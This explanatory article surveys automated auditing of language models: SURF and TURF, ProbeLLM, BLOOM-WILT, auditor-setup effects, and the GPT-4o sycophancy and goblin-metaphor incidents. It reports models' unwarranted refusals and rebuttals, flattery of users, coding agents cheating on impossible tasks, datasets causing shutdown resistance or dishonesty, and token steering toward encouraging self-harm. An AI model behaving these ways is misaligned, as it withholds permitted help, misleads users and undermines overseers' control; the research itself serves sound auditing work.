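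If $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it, the weight of attribute $a$ is

$$w(a)=\sum_{j:\,a\in A_j}s_j.$$

Suppose SURF has kept three prompts. A yes-or-no question about arithmetic scored 90, a yes-or-no question in Russian scored 80, and another prompt in Russian scored 30. The weights are 170 for "yes-or-no question", 110 for "in Russian" and 90 for "about arithmetic", so the program draws "yes-or-no question" 46% of the time.

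An attribute that appears in none of the kept prompts has a weight of 0, so each search soon concentrates on a few kinds of prompt. Murray and colleagues therefore ran about 15 searches in parallel, which settled on different kinds of prompt. Scores usually stopped rising after 5 to 15 rounds. One prompt that scored 91 was a question to a Claude model about whether it remembered Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law. The model replied that the question was a fabricated jailbreak attempt (a trick to get around its safety training).

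The researchers searched seven models for five behaviours that are useful in some situations but not in others. For each combination of model and behaviour, they examined the 75 best results and counted those that violated the rubric.

| Model | Unwarranted refusal | Unwarranted rebuttal | Analysis that ignores the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
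| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

### Shares of search results

These percentages apply only to the prompts that a search kept, so they are not error rates in ordinary use. A search of 15 runs, each with 5 to 15 rounds, sends the model between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and discards nearly all of them. Haiku's 52% means that 39 of the 75 remaining prompts produced an unwarranted rebuttal. If those were the only failures among 81,000 prompts, the rate would be about 1 in 2,000, but the search may have discarded other failures. The search's prompts also differ from those that users write. The figures suggest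 that unwarranted rebuttals are easier to find in Haiku than in Opus, but not that Haiku's users see them six times as often.

A result of 0% is also weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have been less effective at finding unneeded mathematics. They took the attributes from the prompts used to train Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), so SURF could miss a failure whose trigger is rare among those prompts. This choice may also have made Tülu 3's own failures easier to find. The choice of judge may have affected the results too, since the researchers used Opus 4.5 to help score the answers, and Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates of rebuttals and refusals. However, it did not do unusually well in the other columns, so any leniency towards its own answers did not extend to every behaviour.

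To test whether the failures were one-offs, the researchers took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to every version. Except in the mathematics search, failure rates generally stayed in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. This is good evidence that the search finds persistent weaknesses.

Some of these weaknesses may be rarer in the companies' own apps. Murray and colleagues repeated the search and the robustness test with the system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and failures were much less frequent but still occurred.

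### Tracing a failure to the training data

SURF can find a prompt that makes a model fail, but it can't show where the model learned the failure. Murray and colleagues built TURF to trace this, and it needs the complete post-training dataset. A language model first writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training answer. A program then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning.

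For each failure, one language model describes the faulty answer without seeing the rubric, and another picks the descriptions that best explain the violation. For each description picked, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data, then counts how often each cluster appears among the prompts for those answers. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose cluster appears most often.

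SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code in response to formal language. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

TURF does not correct for how common an attribute is, so the number of hits alone can mislead. An attribute present in 60% of all training prompts would get about 600 hits for any behaviour, and could outrank a rarer attribute that is the real trigger. The separate count of "elucidate" is therefore important evidence.

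A very small part of the data can be enough to cause a failure. Tülu 3 sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training examples teach it who made it. Someone reading examples at random would need to read about 12,800 for a 95% chance of seeing one of these, and would probably find nothing wrong with it.

Accidental cues can also affect test scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use SymPy, a software package that Tülu 3 cannot run, so the model sometimes makes up the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another collection without changing their meaning, Tülu 3's use of SymPy rose by half and its accuracy fell. They also reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu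 3's data-extraction exercises. The model's answers became 70% shorter and its performance fell by 14%, but the reformatting had little effect on a model trained on other data.

### Changing the data to test the cause

The best evidence that the data cause these failures comes from training new models on altered data. Tülu 3's training set includes about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, along with answers that reject it. Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues trained models on varying numbers of these rejections and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Models trained on fewer rejections or more correct answers were less likely to deny true facts, and all the models still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time.

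The 250 questions belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. Leaving out the rest of this dataset also reduced unwarranted denials, so someone who inspected only the questions about inventions would have found just part of the cause.

Another experiment examined a harmless behaviour in Tülu 3, which tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with parts labelled 1 and 2. Models trained without the phrase never used it.

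Training data can reveal the cause of a failure and suggest a repair, but some repairs do not require the original data. For example, developers who know that a model denies true facts about inventions can add correct examples without knowing what caused the behaviour. Knowing the cause helps them choose the right examples and avoid introducing the same pattern again.

TURF searches only the supervised training examples, which teach the model to imitate written answers. Later training with preferences or rewards strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues could not predict which. They traced failures only in Tülu 3. Outsiders cannot use TURF to explain Haiku's arithmetic because Anthropic has not published the model's training data.

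### Could someone have predicted it from the data?

People can have a model's training data and still not foresee what the model will learn from it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had programs search for small training datasets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause.

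In 63% of trials, the 21 participants whose answers counted chose a behaviour that the dataset caused. Guessing would have been right in 50% of trials, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86% of trials, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets caused. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, participants were right in 21% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

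This was a hard test, because the programs had searched for datasets with surprising effects. Each dataset contained only about 150 examples, and some did not have the same effect when the researchers trained on them again. But the problem also occurs in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found only after releasing the model that this dataset had made it more dishonest.

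Automated analysis of training data may do better than reading it when the effect of training closely matches patterns in the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. They used sparse features to find concepts more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then compared a model's answers before and after training. Their dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, while predictions for particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%.

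The analysis revealed that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, rewards answers that comply with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score fell after this training. Bhalla and colleagues measured the feature changes on prompts from Dolci, so the 90% figure is not evidence that they could predict effects on unrelated subjects. The method also requires the full preference dataset, the model's weights and more text for training the sparse autoencoder.

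### From single errors to failure modes

SURF produces a list of prompts that fail, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. ProbeLLM (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to group errors into describable failure modes. It needs no training data or weights, but starts with questions from an existing test set or from the user. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes new questions and works out the correct answers.

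The program organises the questions in a tree, where each new question branches off from an earlier one. It can either look for unfamiliar topics or make small changes to a question it has already tried. To decide where to continue, it calculates a score for each question $v$ that branches off from question $u$:

$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts made from a question and $E$ is the number that led to errors. The square root raises the scores of questions that the program has rarely tried, and $\beta$ sets by how much. If $\beta=1$ and $N(u)=20$, a question with 6 errors in 10 attempts scores 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15, while a question with no errors in its single attempt scores 1.73, so the program explores further from the second question. If it keeps finding no errors there, it soon returns to the first.

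After the search, a language model describes what went wrong in each incorrect answer. ProbeLLM groups the errors by both the question and this description, because grouping by the question alone would tend to put all chemistry questions together even if the mistakes had different causes.

Another language model names each group from a few typical errors and a few from the group's edge. Each error from the edge is paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. If all the errors in a group involve converting units, but the tested model correctly converts kilometres to metres in a similar question, then "fails at converting units" is too broad, and the problem may be conversions with several steps. This comparison addresses the problem with the giraffes behind fences, where a description fits every error but also many correct answers.

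Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with ProbeLLM. When the search started from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the models got between 36% and 86% of the new questions wrong. As before, these percentages apply only to questions the search produced. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM found 19 groups of errors, compared with 4 among the errors on existing tests. However, 37% of Llama's errors and 50.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fitted no group. Human evaluators judged the groups coherent and useful. A stricter test would be to write new questions from each group's description and see whether the model fails on them.

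Training models on 150 to 200 of the errors improved their performance on similar questions without lowering their general test scores. This repair doesn't need the original training data, but it requires permission to train the model. Because ProbeLLM relies on questions with verifiable answers, it could find Haiku's arithmetic failure, but probably not a habit of flattery or a failure to notice distress.

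### Auditors that adapt to the model

Other automated auditors look for behaviours that have no single correct answer. One of them, BLOOM, takes a short description of a behaviour and uses a language model to invent situations in which it might occur, talk to the model under test, and score the conversations. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM to find rare behaviour faster. The auditor revises its approach based on which conversations scored highest, and the program also steers the tested model's choice of words.

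Language models write one token at a time, choosing each according to a probability. Let $p(t)$ be the normal probability of token $t$, and $q(t)$ its probability when hidden instructions ask the same model to show the behaviour. WILT chooses tokens with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(t)\propto p(t)\,q(t)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the harmful one has a probability of 1% normally and 90% under the hidden instructions. With $\beta=1$, the products are 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the harmful token and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the other, so the harmful token's probability rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. WILT also excludes tokens that the model would almost never choose normally, which keeps the answers plausible.

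WILT scored higher than the original BLOOM in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%. The score measures how strongly the behaviour appears in conversations designed to produce it, so 100% does not mean that the model encourages self-harm in every conversation. To match the score of one steered answer, the researchers needed between 11 and 898 ordinary answers, depending on the model and behaviour. This number could differ greatly even between behaviours with similar scores.

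WILT doesn't use the training data or the weights, but it needs the model's probability for every next token, which many companies do not provide. It can still be useful to developers, who have those probabilities and will eventually have so many users that a rare answer will occur.

An auditor's score can also depend heavily on its setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks. They gave the auditor different background material and rated cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor could draw on a real codebase, the average rating fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and model. When it could read records of the model's earlier behaviour on a related test, the average for another pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of this increase also appeared when the auditor saw only a summary of the test,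 so the auditor may have taken ideas from the summary for tempting the model to cheat.

There was no consistent effect on the other two behaviours studied, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Still, a low score from one set-up could mean the auditor did not find the right situation, and scores from different set-ups are not comparable.

### Failures that came to light after release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company recognised the problem over the following weekend, after monitoring early use and user feedback. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

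Before release, the update generally scored well on prepared test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were studying related problems.

OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that each looked beneficial combined to cause the model's sycophancy. One change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably favoured flattery, and a trial that measured what users liked could easily have had the same bias. An automated auditor might have found the problem if someone had asked it to look for sycophancy. But that would not have settled whether to delay the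 release, and OpenAI had already decided that the experts' doubts were not a good enough reason to do so.

A harmless failure is a clearer example of what developers can learn from their own records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff investigated its verbal habits and found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. This did not alarm them until the habit became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

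Usage records then pointed to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other answers. The researchers compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

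The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks that training first rewarded the creature words and that some of the resulting answers then became training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with unexpected raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creature words such as "goblin", and filtered examples containing them out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still overused these words, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress them. Outside auditors could also have counted the words, but they would have needed the usage records, rewards and training examples to trace the overuse to its source.
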